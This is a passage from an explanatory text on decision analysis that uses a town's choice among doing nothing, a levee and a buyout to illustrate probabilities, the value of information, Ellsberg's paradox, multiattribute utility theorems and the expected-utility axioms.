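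| The river floods and a levee would hold | 0.4 | (0, 400) | (20, 0) | (40, 0) |
| The river floods and a levee would fail | 0.1 | (0, 400) | (20, 400) | (40, 0) |

The analyst gets p_j(x) from this table by adding the probabilities of all the states in which alternative j leads to x. This gives the same three distributions as the tree.

The council would make a serious mistake if it chose "the homes flood" and "the homes stay dry" as its states. These are not states in Savage's sense, because the levee reduces the probability that the homes flood from 0.5 to 0.1. Treating them as states would make doing nothing look better in every case, since it costs 20 million dollars less than the levee whether or not the homes flood.

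In Keeney's notation, the probabilities can depend directly on the act. Suppose the council could also dredge the channel, which would cut the chance of a flood from 0.5 to 0.3. In Keeney's form, the council writes down those two numbers. In Savage's form, it must also judge how likely the river is to flood whether or not it is dredged, to flood only if it is not dredged, and to flood only if it is. Ranking the alternatives does not require these extra judgements.

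p_j(x) is the probability that x would happen *if* the council chose j. It is easily mistaken for an ordinary conditional probability, the chance of x given the news that the council has chosen j. Suppose the council finds that, among similar towns, homes flooded in 20 of the 100 that built levees but in only 10 of the 100 that did not, because mostly towns on dangerous rivers build them. If the council uses 0.2 for the levee and 0.1 for doing nothing, their expected utilities are 0.708 and 0.93, and the homes stay unprotected. But building a levee would not make the council's own river more dangerous, and would still prevent most of the flooding.

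Philosophers call the theory that uses these probabilities causal decision theory. Its rival, evidential decision theory, uses the probability of each outcome given that the choice is made. Evidential theorists can reply that a council which already knows its own river learns nothing about it from its own vote, so the two theories agree in that case. The theories can disagree only when the choice still gives evidence about something it does not affect.

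### The value of information

The probabilities depend on what the council knows, so an analyst can calculate what the council would gain from knowing more. For each possible answer to a question, the analyst finds the highest expected utility among the alternatives, then averages these utilities over the answers. The *value of information* is this average minus the expected utility of the best choice without the answer.

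Learning for free and with certainty whether the river will flood raises the council's expected utility from 0.774 to 0.854. The whole gain of 0.5 × (1 − 0.84) = 0.08 comes from a "no", which saves the cost of an unnecessary levee. After a "yes" the council builds the levee, as it would have anyway. Information that cannot change the choice has no value, and free information cannot lower expected utility because the council can always ignore it.

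Real information is imperfect. Raiffa taught this kind of problem as a tree with four moves: choose an experiment, see its result, choose an act, and learn the truth. Statisticians who accepted only frequencies refused to supply the probabilities needed for the second and fourth moves. Suppose a hydrological survey gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not a flood is coming. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flood becomes 0.8 after a warning and 0.2 after an all-clear. The council builds the levee after a warning (expected utility 0.734) and does nothing after an all-clear (0.86), for an average of 0.797. The survey adds only 0.023, less than a third of what perfect foreknowledge adds.

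Two pieces of information can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Learning only whether a levee would hold adds 0.028 to the council's expected utility, and learning only whether the river will flood adds 0.08, but learning both adds 0.122. The buyout ranks last without this information, but it is the best choice when the council knows that the river will flood and that a levee would fail.

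Howard found the same effect in "Information Value Theory" (1966), another paper in Howard and Matheson's collection. A company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its rivals' lowest bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Without further information, its best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. If it knew its own cost, the expected profit would be 28/96; if it knew the rivals' lowest bid, 54/96; if it knew both, 56/96. The rivals' lowest bid has only twice the range of the cost, but knowing it raises the expected profit by 27 times as much, because the company can use it to control whether it wins the contract.

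Howard's calculation relies on his assumption that the company's bid affected neither its cost nor the rival bids. A clairvoyant cannot say whether the homes will flood until told whether the town will build a levee, so the question has to be about a state that the act does not influence.

### Ellsberg's urn and sets of probabilities

All these calculations assume that the council can settle on a single set of probabilities. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that are evidence against this assumption. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball. Many people would rather win $100 if it is red than if it is black. Many of the same people would rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

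No single distribution fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black, while the second requires the reverse, because yellow wins in both bets and cancels out. A different utility function would not resolve the conflict, since the only prizes are $100 and nothing. People seem to be avoiding unknown odds. The council might likewise distinguish between a 0.5 based on two centuries of records and a 0.5 chosen because it has no information, but the levee's expected utility is 0.774 either way.

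Raiffa replied the same year with an argument based on a coin toss. People who make Ellsberg's choices prefer a package that bets on red after heads and on black or yellow after tails to one that bets on black after heads and on red or yellow after tails. Yet whichever ball is drawn, both packages win with probability one half. Defenders of Ellsberg's choices answer that the coin removes the unknown odds, so someone can prefer each part of the first package without preferring the whole.

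Other theorists replaced the single distribution with a set of distributions. Suppose the council will say only that the probability of a flood is between 0.3 and 0.6. Doing nothing then has an expected utility between 0.58 and 0.79, the levee between 0.76 and 0.80, and the buyout exactly 0.60. A rule called *interval dominance* eliminates any alternative whose highest expected utility is below another's lowest. It eliminates the buyout but not the other two, whose ranges overlap.

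This rule is too cautious here. It compares doing nothing on a safe river with building the levee on a dangerous one, although the river is the same in both cases. The levee is better at every probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The council can compare the alternatives one probability at a time because its choice does not affect the river.

Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, used both kinds of comparison on a real case. In November 2012 people found marmorkrebs, an invasive crayfish that reproduces by cloning, in Swedish water. The next spring nobody knew whether any had survived the winter, and trial fishing that summer caught none. The researchers put the prior probability that crayfish were still there between 0.1 and 0.9, and the chance that the fishing would detect them between 0.1 and 0.5. Given that the fishing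 caught none, Bayes' rule puts the probability that crayfish remained between about 0.05 and 0.89. An expert with more than 30 years' experience scored six options on ecological harm, how long the harm would last, feasibility and cost. He gave ranges rather than exact weights for the importance of each criterion.

| Option | Chance of removing any crayfish | All ranges at once | Prior and detection chance fixed |
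|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing except inform the public | 0 | stays | stays |
| Remove crayfish by fishing | 0.05 to 0.25 | stays | stays |
| Drain and remove by hand | 0.3 to 0.5 | stays | stays |
| Drain, dredge and sieve | 0.4 to 0.7 | stays | drops out |
| Drain and use a biocide | 1 | drops out | drops out |
| Drain, raise the pH and remove by hand | 0.7 to 0.8 | drops out | drops out |

The biocide was certain to work, but it scored so badly on everything else that it was eliminated across the whole range of probabilities and weights. No option could affect the prior or the detection chance, so in the last column Sahlin and colleagues fixed these two at each combination of their extreme values and compared the options there. This eliminated one more option and left three.

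The managers did nothing. Sahlin and colleagues concluded that fishing would have been better, but the ranges alone rule out neither option. Fishing is better only if we add the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, and the managers may not have wanted to be that cautious.

The ranges also bring back some of the false precision they were meant to avoid, because someone still has to choose their endpoints. If the council sets the lower limit on the probability of a flood at 0.3, the levee ranks first. If it sets the limit at 0.25, doing nothing is better at one end of the range and the levee is better at the other, so the council cannot rank them.

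## The theory of step three: one utility function over several attributes

In his paper on environmental decisions, Keeney warned against comparing alternatives by their average outcomes. The council could calculate such averages from its probability distributions, which give 200 flooded homes if it does nothing and 40 if it builds the levee. Keeney imagined two options that differ only in their effect on the fish in a stream. One kills half the fish for certain, and the other has an even chance of killing all of them or none. Both kill half on average, but he wrote that most people would prefer the certain loss. This is probably because the fish can recover if half of them survive but not if they all die. Averaging misses this difference because it gives every fish the same weight.

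A utility function avoids this mistake because the analyst converts each outcome into a number before averaging. If losing no fish has utility 1, losing all of them 0 and losing half 0.8, the certain loss of half scores 0.8 and the gamble 0.5. The council's average of 40 flooded homes also comes from a gamble, in which either the levee holds and no homes flood or it fails and all 400 do.

### The curve for a single attribute

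In the earlier standard gamble, the analyst named a sure cost and the council supplied a probability. Tamura (1986), in *Multiobjective Decision Making*, described the reverse procedure, in which the analyst fixes the probability at one half and asks for the certainty equivalent. Suppose the council says that a sure cost of 24 million dollars is exactly as bad as an even chance of paying nothing or 40 million. Paying nothing has utility 1 and paying 40 million has utility 0, so the lottery's expected utility is 0.5, and a cost of 24 million therefore has utility 0.5.

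The analyst then repeats the question for costs below and above 24 million. The council judges 13 million as bad as an even chance of paying nothing or 24 million, so 13 million has utility 0.75. It judges 33 million as bad as an even chance of paying 24 or 40 million, so 33 million has utility 0.25. A smooth curve through the five points gives 20 million a utility of about 0.6, which agrees with the council's earlier answer.

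The first 13 million dollars of cost uses up a quarter of the utility scale. The next quarter takes 11 million, the next 9 million and the last 7 million, so an extra million lowers utility more when the council has already spent a lot. A curve that bends this way is concave, and the council is *risk averse*, meaning it would rather pay a lottery's average cost for certain than face the lottery. Someone who is *risk neutral* has a straight line and cares only about the average. Someone who is *risk prone* has a convex curve and prefers the lottery. The council would pay 24 million to avoid a lottery that costs 20 million on average. The 4 million difference is its *risk premium*.

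To compare how risk averse two people are, an analyst needs a measure of how sharply the curve bends. The second derivative u″ will not do, because doubling every utility doubles it without changing any preference. John Pratt solved this by dividing by the slope. His measure, from *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a paper of 1964, is

r(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x).

Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, pointed out that r contains all the essential information about u. Integrating r, taking the exponential and integrating again recovers u, apart from its arbitrary zero and unit.

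For small risks, the risk premium is roughly r times half the variance. The council's answers fit an exponential curve, and r is constant along it, at about 0.02 per million dollars, if the analyst measures money left over instead of money spent. An even chance of paying nothing or 40 million dollars has a variance of 400, so the rule gives a premium of 4 million, which matches the council's answer. For a coin toss that wins or loses 2 million, the premium is about 40,000 dollars.

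Because r is constant, the council would pay the same premium to avoid a given gamble whether the town was rich or poor. If r fell as the town got richer, the council would pay less to avoid the same gamble, and Pratt called this decreasing risk aversion. *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Sicherman, 1975) offered users linear, exponential and piecewise linear curves. The exponential curve is convenient because it needs only one certainty equivalent, but the analyst should still check that the decision maker's risk aversion is constant.

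### Independence conditions and questions that test them

Six attributes with five levels each make 15,625 consequences, too many for an analyst to ask a standard gamble about each one. Independence conditions let the analyst ask about one or two attributes at a time and calculate the utility of every consequence from the answers.

*Preferential independence* is a condition on trade-offs and involves no probabilities. If the town also counts wetland lost, the analyst can ask how much more the council would spend to cut the number of flooded homes from 100 to 50, first with 10 acres lost and then with 500. If the condition holds, the two answers should be the same.

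*Utility independence* concerns lotteries. The council gave its certainty equivalent of 24 million assuming that the homes stay dry. The analyst now asks for it again, assuming that all 400 homes flood. A council that expects to need money for rebuilding might be more cautious and say 28 million, in which case cost is not utility independent of flooding. The analyst has to test separately whether flooding is utility independent of cost, because one direction can hold without the other. That test is easy here because there are only two possible flood levels, so it is enough that the council prefers dry homes at every cost.

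Keeney first called the condition risk independence and defined it with Pratt's measure, r. An attribute is risk independent if its r does not depend on the levels of the others. He then restated the condition using preferences among lotteries, so that it would also cover bundles of attributes and attributes that do not vary smoothly. The condition is quite strong. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, observed that for health and wealth it means a person's wealth would never affect their choice between risky treatments, and their health would never affect their choice between financial gambles.

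*Additive independence* is stronger still. The analyst offers the council two lotteries:

- an even chance of the best on both attributes (no cost, dry homes) or the worst on both (40 million spent, 400 homes flooded);
- an even chance of no cost with 400 homes flooded, or 40 million spent with dry homes.

Each lottery has a one-half chance of no cost and a one-half chance of dry homes. The lotteries differ only in how they combine the good and bad levels. A council whose preferences are additively independent must be indifferent between them, and between any other pair built this way. Peter Fishburn based his definition of independence on such pairs in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965). He noted that most rating procedures already relied on independence, often implicitly, although nobody had defined it satisfactorily for consequences with several dimensions.

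The council in the flood example fails this test. The lottery between both attributes at their best and both at their worst has an expected utility of 0.50. The other lottery has an expected utility of 0.45, which is half of 0.3 plus half of 0.6.

### The theorem for two attributes

If two attributes are utility independent of each other, the utility of any consequence depends only on the two single-attribute utility curves and a few constants. Keeney's 1971 proof is short. Let x be cost and y be flooding, with worst levels x₀ and y₀, and let u(x₀, y₀) = 0.

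1. Cost is utility independent of flooding, so the council ranks cost lotteries in the same way at every flood level. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero and unit. Therefore u(x, y) = f(y) u(x, y₀) + g(y), where f(y) is positive.
2. Flooding is utility independent of cost, so by the same reasoning u(x, y) = F(x) u(x₀, y) + G(x).
3. Setting x = x₀ in step 1 gives g(y) = u(x₀, y). Setting y = y₀ in step 2 gives G(x) = u(x, y₀).
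4. The two expressions for u(x, y) must be equal, so f(y) u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y) = F(x) u(x₀, y) + u(x, y₀). Rearranging gives

   [f(y) − 1] / u(x₀, y) = [F(x) − 1] / u(x, y₀).

5. The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x. Changing the cost cannot change the left side, so it cannot change the right side either. Both sides must equal the same constant, k.
6. Hence F(x) = 1 + k u(x, y₀). Putting this into step 2 gives

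   u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y) + k u(x, y₀) u(x₀, y).

The division in step 4 is impossible at the worst levels, where the denominators are zero, but the final formula holds there too. Conversely, if a utility function has this form, the two attributes are utility independent of each other.

For the council, u(x, y₀) is 0.3 times the cost utility and u(x₀, y) is 0.6 times the flood utility. The best consequence has utility 1, so 1 = 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.18k. The coefficient of the product term, 0.18k, is therefore 0.1, as in the council's formula, and k is about 0.56. Because of this term, keeping the homes dry adds 0.6 to utility if the town has spent 40 million, 0.66 if it has spent 20 million and 0.7 if nothing.

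Keeney tried the method on the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. The attributes were the percentage of requested blood that the hospital could not supply and the percentage that went unused past its legal lifetime. He confirmed the utility independence conditions with the nurse, applied the theorem directly and judged that the resulting function represented the nurse's preferences reasonably well. The nurse had a liberal arts degree and no formal scientific training, but Keeney thought the procedure went very smoothly.

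### Three or more attributes

With more attributes, preferential independence can do much of the work. Keeney proved the main theorem in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974). Choose one attribute, say cost. Suppose that cost is utility independent of all the others, and that cost paired with any other attribute is preferentially independent of the rest. Then the utility function has one of two forms. One is the *additive* form,

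u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ,

and the other is the *multiplicative* form,

1 + k u = (1 + k k₁u₁)(1 + k k₂u₂) … (1 + k kₙuₙ).

Here each uᵢ is a single-attribute utility function scaled from 0 to 1, each kᵢ is a scaling constant, and k is a nonzero constant greater than −1. With two attributes, multiplying out the multiplicative form gives the formula Keeney proved in 1971.

The number of conditions to check is the same as the number of attributes. For cost, flooding and wetland, the analyst checks that

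- the trade-off between cost and flooding does not depend on wetland;
- the trade-off between cost and wetland does not depend on flooding;
- the council's attitude to cost lotteries does not depend on either.

In each of these questions, the council trades off at most two attributes and considers uncertainty about at most one. Either form then requires n single-attribute curves and n scaling constants. For six attributes with five levels each, the council assesses six constants and 18 points between the best and worst levels, instead of thousands of separate gambles.

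The analyst can calculate k from the scaling constants. The best consequence has utility 1 on every scale, so

1 + k = (1 + k k₁)(1 + k k₂) … (1 + k kₙ).

If the scaling constants add up to 1, the additive form applies. If they add up to less than 1, k is positive, and if they add up to more, k lies between −1 and 0. For example, constants of 0.3 for cost, 0.4 for flooding and 0.1 for wetland add up to 0.8, so k is positive. Multiplying out the equation for k and dividing by k leaves 0.2 = 0.19k + 0.012k², and the solution above −1 is about 0.99.

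### Finding the scaling constants

Keeney and Sicherman described two questions that determine the scaling constants. One is a standard gamble on a whole consequence. The analyst describes a consequence with one attribute at its best level and the others at their worst, and a lottery that gives the best level of every attribute with probability p and the worst level of every attribute with probability 1 − p. The analyst then asks what value of p makes the two equally good. That value is the scaling constant for the attribute at its best level.

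The other question involves no probabilities. Suppose the council allows for partial floods, gives 220 flooded homes a utility of 0.5, and considers spending 40 million with 220 homes flooded as bad as spending nothing with all 400 flooded. The first consequence has a utility of 0.5 times the scaling constant for flooding, and the second has a utility equal to the scaling constant for cost, so the constant for cost is half the constant for flooding. Analysts usually use a gamble to find the largest constant and trade-offs like this one to find the others.

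Both questions use the worst levels of the attributes, which decision makers often find hard to imagine. Keeney and Sicherman conceded that they asked such questions because the arithmetic was simple, and that the theory did not require such difficult questions. A pair of equally good consequences at moderate levels would also give an equation for the constants, but solving several such equations by hand was tedious. Their program, MUFCAP, solved them. It also drew curves through consequences that the user's answers implied were equally good, so that the user could check whether they seemed equally good.

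The scaling constants depend on the range of each attribute, so they do not measure the general importance of cost or flooding. Suppose the council drops the buyout, and the highest cost becomes 20 million. The worst consequence is now a 20 million dollar levee that fails, which had utility 0.18 on the old scale. On a new scale that gives this consequence 0 and the best consequence 1, the scaling constant for cost falls from 0.3 to (0.3 − 0.18) / 0.82, or about 0.15. The constant for flooding rises from 0.6 to about 0.80, although the council's preferences have not changed. An analyst who asks "How important is cost?" without naming a range therefore cannot use the answer.

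### What the sign of k means

A positive k means that the attributes are worth more together, as with Abbas's example of a left shoe and a right shoe. Most people would rather have an even chance of a pair or nothing than a single shoe for certain. The council has a positive k, so it prefers the gamble between both attributes at their best and both at their worst to one that always leaves one attribute at its worst.

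With a negative k, the attributes partly substitute for each other. Suppose the attributes are food this year and food next year, and a person will starve only if both years are bad. That person would rather be certain of one good year than risk two bad ones. Abbas calls this multivariate risk aversion. It can seem natural even when nobody would starve, so the analyst should describe the two lotteries to the council directly. If the council prefers the lottery in which one attribute always comes out well, its answers of 0.3 and 0.6 are too low.

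A multiplicative utility function has a single constant k, so it can represent only one multiattribute risk attitude. Fischer, Kamlet and colleagues, in *Risk Preferences for Gains and Losses in Multiple Objective Decision Making*, cite an earlier experiment in which managers were multiattribute risk averse for gains and risk prone for losses. Neither the additive nor the multiplicative form can represent that pattern.

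The council may want to avoid the product term altogether. The weighted sum used earlier, with one-third of the weight on cost and two-thirds on flooding, still ranks the levee first but makes doing nothing and the buyout tie. The tie depends on how the analyst makes the constants add up to 1:

| Scaling constants (cost, flooding) | Do nothing | Levee | Buyout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative: 0.3, 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.774 | 0.60 |
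| Additive: 0.333, 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.80 | 0.667 |
| Additive: 0.4, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Additive: 0.3, 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The council can choose the levee without deciding which of its answers to change. If building a levee turned out to be impossible, the choice between the other two options would depend on that decision.

### Which probabilities each form needs

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so under the additive form the analyst can calculate expected utility from a separate probability distribution for each attribute, without knowing whether high costs tend to come with floods. The multiplicative form contains a product, and the expected value of a product depends on how the two attributes vary together. The analyst then needs their *joint distribution*, which gives the probability of each combination of levels.

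In the flood example each alternative has a fixed cost, so the question doesn't arise. But suppose another plan has an even chance of costing nothing or 40 million and an even chance of leaving the homes dry or flooded. Its expected utility depends on the connection between them:

| Connection between cost and flooding | Multiplicative form (0.3, 0.6) | Additive form (0.333, 0.667) |
|---|---|---|
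| Low cost always comes with dry homes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No connection | 0.475 | 0.50 |
| Low cost always comes with flooded homes | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Keeney found a shortcut for attributes that are both probabilistically independent and utility independent of each other. The analyst can replace each uncertain attribute with its certainty equivalent and look up the utility of the result. Analysts have sometimes assumed probabilistic independence for convenience. Keeney and Sicherman's program accepted only alternatives whose attributes were probabilistically independent, and the Mexico City airport study they used as an illustration also assumed independence to simplify the calculations.

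### When independence fails

The simplest remedy is to redefine the attributes. If the council is more cautious about money when homes flood because it will have to pay for rebuilding, the analyst can replace the cost of the plan with total public spending, including repairs. The council's attitude to that total may no longer depend on the flood.

Another remedy is *nesting*, in which the analyst treats a group of attributes as one and gives the group its own multiplicative function inside the larger one. The Mexico City study did this for the airport's capacity in 1975, 1985 and 1995. Each nested group adds a scaling constant, which allows the trade-off between two attributes to depend on a third.

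If each attribute is still utility independent of the others but preferential independence fails, the utility function has the *multilinear* form. For three attributes, this is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃.

With three attributes, the constants come from the utilities of the eight consequences in which each attribute is at its best or worst level. Two of these utilities are 1 and 0 by definition, which leaves six to assess. Keeney described a study by Yntema and Klem that used this form to represent how twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. Ten attributes would require assessing 1,022 utilities, so Keeney considered the additive and multiplicative forms the practical ones for four or more attributes.

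Where utility independence itself fails, Tamura recommended *convex dependence*, which he had developed with Yutaka Nakamura. Suppose the council's utility for a cost of 20 million is 0.6 when no homes flood and 0.8 when all 400 do. The analyst assesses the whole utility curve for cost at both flood levels and with 200 homes flooded. If the curve for 200 homes is a weighted mix of the other two, with the same weights at every cost, those two curves are enough to represent the curves for all other flood levels. If not, the analyst adds the third curve to the mix and tests the new mix at another flood level.

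Tamura used pollution and consumption as an example. When people consume a lot, they may hardly mind a little pollution but feel much worse as the environment approaches its worst state. When they consume little, each additional step of pollution may bother them equally. Tamura's utility curves were hypothetical, but they show how utility independence can fail in an ordinary public decision.

Abbas described another kind of dependence, in which preferences between lotteries on one attribute can change only once as the other attribute increases. A buyer might prefer house A but settle for house B until they have enough money. After they switch to A, getting richer will not make them return to B.

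How much this matters in practice is unclear. Keeney and Sicherman thought the simple forms were often good approximations, because a ranking may depend much more on the scaling constants than on small changes in the curves. Abbas tested the multiplicative form on preferences he had built with one kind of dependence and found that it could lead to the wrong choice about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The figure applies only to that kind of dependence, and some of the wrong choices may have been between nearly equal options. Still, it is high enough that an analyst should ask the independence questions instead of assuming the answers.

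### Howard's single value measure

Howard's method, which puts a single value on each outcome before considering risk, does not need the independence conditions. The analyst calculates these values with a *value function*, which treats each consequence as certain. *Foundations of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Abbas, 2015) follows this order, introducing the value measure one chapter before risk attitude.

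Abbas illustrated the method with a medical example adapted from Howard. The attributes are yearly consumption x, in dollars, and health y, which runs from 0 (instant painless death) to 1 (the patient's current health). The value function is xy^η, where η is the percentage of consumption that the patient would give up to avoid a one per cent loss of health. If η is 2, consuming 50,000 dollars a year at health 0.9 is worth the same to the patient as consuming 50,000 × 0.9² = 40,500 dollars a year at current health.

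A treatment offers a 0.8 chance of full health, worth 50,000 dollars, and a 0.2 chance of health 0.5, worth 12,500 dollars. Its average value is 42,500 dollars, so a risk-neutral patient accepts it. A patient with an exponential utility curve whose r is 1/20,000 values it the same as a certain 35,100 dollars and refuses it. The analyst needed to know one trade-off and one attitude to risk. The method does not require utility independence, which fails here because the patient's risk aversion about consumption falls as health gets worse.

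Matheson and Abbas showed in *Utility transversality* (2005) that once the value function is settled, only one dimension of risk attitude remains to be assessed. The decision maker therefore has fewer questions to answer. But a council that wanted to be very cautious about homes and only slightly cautious about money could not choose those two attitudes separately, as it could with Keeney's method.

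The method can still go wrong if the value function is too simple. A weighted sum of the attribute levels assumes a constant trade-off, but Abbas objected that nobody would exchange air for wealth at the same rate whether they had plenty of air or almost none. According to *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), the standard value function in practice is nevertheless additive, usually with a separate curve for each attribute. One study for the US Air Force summed the values of 134 attributes to compare 43 concepts for future systems.

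Suppose the flood council follows Howard and says it would pay 60 million dollars to keep all 400 homes dry, whatever else it has spent. Each consequence then has a single total loss. With r at 0.02 per million dollars, the certainty equivalents are:

| Alternative | Possible total loss (million dollars) | Average loss | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 or 60, with equal probability | 30 | 38.5 |
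| Levee | 20 with probability 0.9, 80 with probability 0.1 | 26 | 30.4 |
| Buyout | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The ranking is the same as under Keeney's method, but the preferences differ. For this council, an even chance of both attributes at their best or both at their worst means losing either nothing or 100 million. An even chance of either attribute at its best with the other at its worst means losing 40 or 60 million. Both lotteries lose 50 million on average, so a risk-averse council must prefer the second. The original council, with its answers of 0.3 and 0.6, preferred the first. Under Howard's method, with the price of 60 million and the same r, the scaling constants would be about 0.64 and 0.81, and k would be negative.

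No council can hold both sets of preferences. Either the amount it would pay to keep the homes dry depends on how much it has already spent, or some of its answers were mistaken. An analyst who tries both methods can offer the council the two lotteries and let it decide which answers to change.

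## The theory of step four: why rank by expected utility

With the probabilities from step two and the utilities from step three, the analyst ranks the alternatives by

EU(j) = Σ p_j(x) u(x),

where x runs over whole consequences. The levee's sum therefore has two terms, one for a levee that holds and one for a levee that fails.

### Why the sum does not run over attributes

The formula is easy to get wrong because step one produces a list of attributes, and summing over them looks natural. Jureta (2015) made this mistake in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* while relating decision analysis to requirements engineering, the work of deciding what a planned software system must do. He restated the four steps accurately but then wrote the quantity to maximise as a sum over attributes. Each term is the probability of a level on that attribute times the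 utility of that level, and he required the probabilities to add up to 1 across the attributes.

For the levee, the attributes are cost and flooded homes. The cost is certain to be 20 million dollars, and the homes stay dry with probability 0.9. These probabilities add up to 1.9. They have no reason to add up to 1, because the town gets a cost *and* a number of flooded homes, not one or the other. If the analyst ignores that requirement and does the sum anyway, the levee scores 1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. Doing nothing also scores 1.5, so the formula cannot separate the council's best alternative from the one it should reject. Multiplying each term by its scaling constant helps, but still doesn't give expected utility:

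| Alternative | Sum over attributes | Sum with scaling constants | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Levee | 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.774 |
| Buyout | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The middle column would be correct for a council with an additive utility function. This council values low cost and dry homes together more than the sum of their separate values, and a sum over attributes leaves out that extra value. In his next section, Jureta quoted a correct definition by Paul Schoemaker, which sums over whole outcomes with several dimensions, and treated the two formulas as equivalent.

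### Three axioms

The town will build one levee or none. It will end up with a utility of 0.84 or 0.18, never 0.774, so it is not obvious why the average should guide the choice. An insurer can appeal to the long run, but the council cannot. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument does not use the long run at all. It starts from three conditions on preferences among lotteries:

- *Ordering.* The council can compare any two lotteries, and if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
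- *Continuity.* If the council prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability at which a lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence.* Suppose a coin, possibly biased, decides whether the council gets a lottery of its choice or some fixed lottery C. The council should prefer A to B in this situation exactly when it prefers A to B outright, whatever C is.

There is also a background assumption that only the overall probabilities matter, so a lottery whose prize is another lottery is worth the same as a single draw with the same overall probabilities.

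### The proof

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* gives a general proof, and Dean's *Risk and Uncertainty* works through a case with four prizes. The same argument applies to the flood example. Let [t] stand for a lottery that gives the best consequence (no cost, dry homes) with probability t and the worst (40 million spent, 400 homes flooded) with probability 1 − t.

1. *A higher chance of the best consequence is better.* Take t greater than s. The council prefers the best consequence to the worst, so by independence it prefers [t] to the worst consequence for certain. Now [s] is the same as a lottery that gives [t] with probability s/t and the worst consequence otherwise. Replacing that worst consequence with another [t] turns the whole thing into [t]. By independence the replacement is an improvement, so [t] is better than [s].
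2. *Every consequence has a number.* By continuity, some [t] is exactly as good as the consequence x, and by step 1 only one is. Call that probability u(x). It is the council's answer to a standard gamble about x. For a levee that holds it is 0.84, and for a levee that fails it is 0.18.
3. *Substitute.* By independence, the council can replace a prize in a lottery with something equally good without making the lottery better or worse. In the levee lottery, it replaces the levee that holds with [0.84] and the levee that fails with [0.18].
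4. *Multiply out.* The levee lottery now ends in either the best or the worst consequence. The chance of the best is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.774, so the levee is exactly as good as [0.774]. For any alternative the same calculation gives Σ p_j(x) u(x).
5. *Compare.* Doing nothing is as good as [0.65] and the buyout as good as [0.60]. By step 1 the council prefers the alternative with the highest chance of the best consequence, and that chance is the expected utility.

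The figure 0.774 is therefore a probability. The council considers building the levee exactly as good as a lottery with a 77.4 per cent chance of paying nothing and staying dry and a 22.6 per cent chance of paying 40 million and flooding anyway. The converse also holds, since anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all three axioms. To reject the ranking, the council has to reject an axiom or the background assumption about compound lotteries.

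The theorem fixes the utilities apart from their zero and unit. Taking the square root of every utility would leave the order of the five consequences unchanged, but it would raise the expected utility of the buyout to 0.775 and that of doing nothing to 0.774, which reverses the bottom two places. Step four therefore needs more than a ranking of the consequences. Because the zero and unit are arbitrary for each person, the theorem also gives no way to add one councillor's utilities to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two people who rank three holidays identically and accept the same gambles, though one finds the best holiday wonderful and the other finds it only the least bad of the three. The council therefore has to reach a single set of answers by discussion or by a vote.

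### Objections to ordering and continuity

A councillor might be unable to say whether 400 flooded homes are better or worse than some large sum of money. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. The problem disappears if a preference is whatever someone chooses, since a choice has to happen, but if a preference is a judgement, a person can lack one. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey required only that a person could fill in the missing preferences without breaking any other requirement. A council that met only this weaker requirement would have several acceptable utility functions, and the analyst could check whether the levee ranked first under all of them.

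Defenders of transitivity usually point to the *money pump*. Suppose the council prefers the levee to doing nothing, the buyout to the levee, and doing nothing to the buyout. Starting with no plan, it would pay a small fee to switch to the levee, another to switch to the buyout and a third to abandon the buyout. It would then be back where it started, with less money. Larry Temkin, a philosopher who doubts transitivity, argues that what matters can depend on which two options are being compared. Someone choosing among three cars might compare one pair on speed, another on safety and the third on looks. John Broome replied that if the comparison really changes what an option is like, the option's description should include the change, and the preferences are then transitive.

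Continuity seems to fail for extreme outcomes, because many people say they would not accept any risk of death, however small, to gain 10 dollars. But the same people would cross a street, at a small risk of death, to pick up a 10-dollar bill. This suggests that people who refuse such gambles in the abstract accept them every day, though it doesn't prove that everyone's preferences are continuous.

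### What Savage added

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but the council's 0.5 for the river and 0.2 for the levee are somebody's judgements. Savage instead put conditions on preferences among acts, each of which has a consequence in every state. The encyclopedia lists six:

- The decision maker can put all acts in order.
- If two acts have the same consequence in some state, that state does not affect which one is better.
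- The ranking of consequences is the same in every state that could happen.
- Which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- The decision maker prefers some act to another.
- States can be divided so finely that changing the consequence on any one small piece never reverses a strict preference. Adding a long series of coin tosses to the description of each state would do this.

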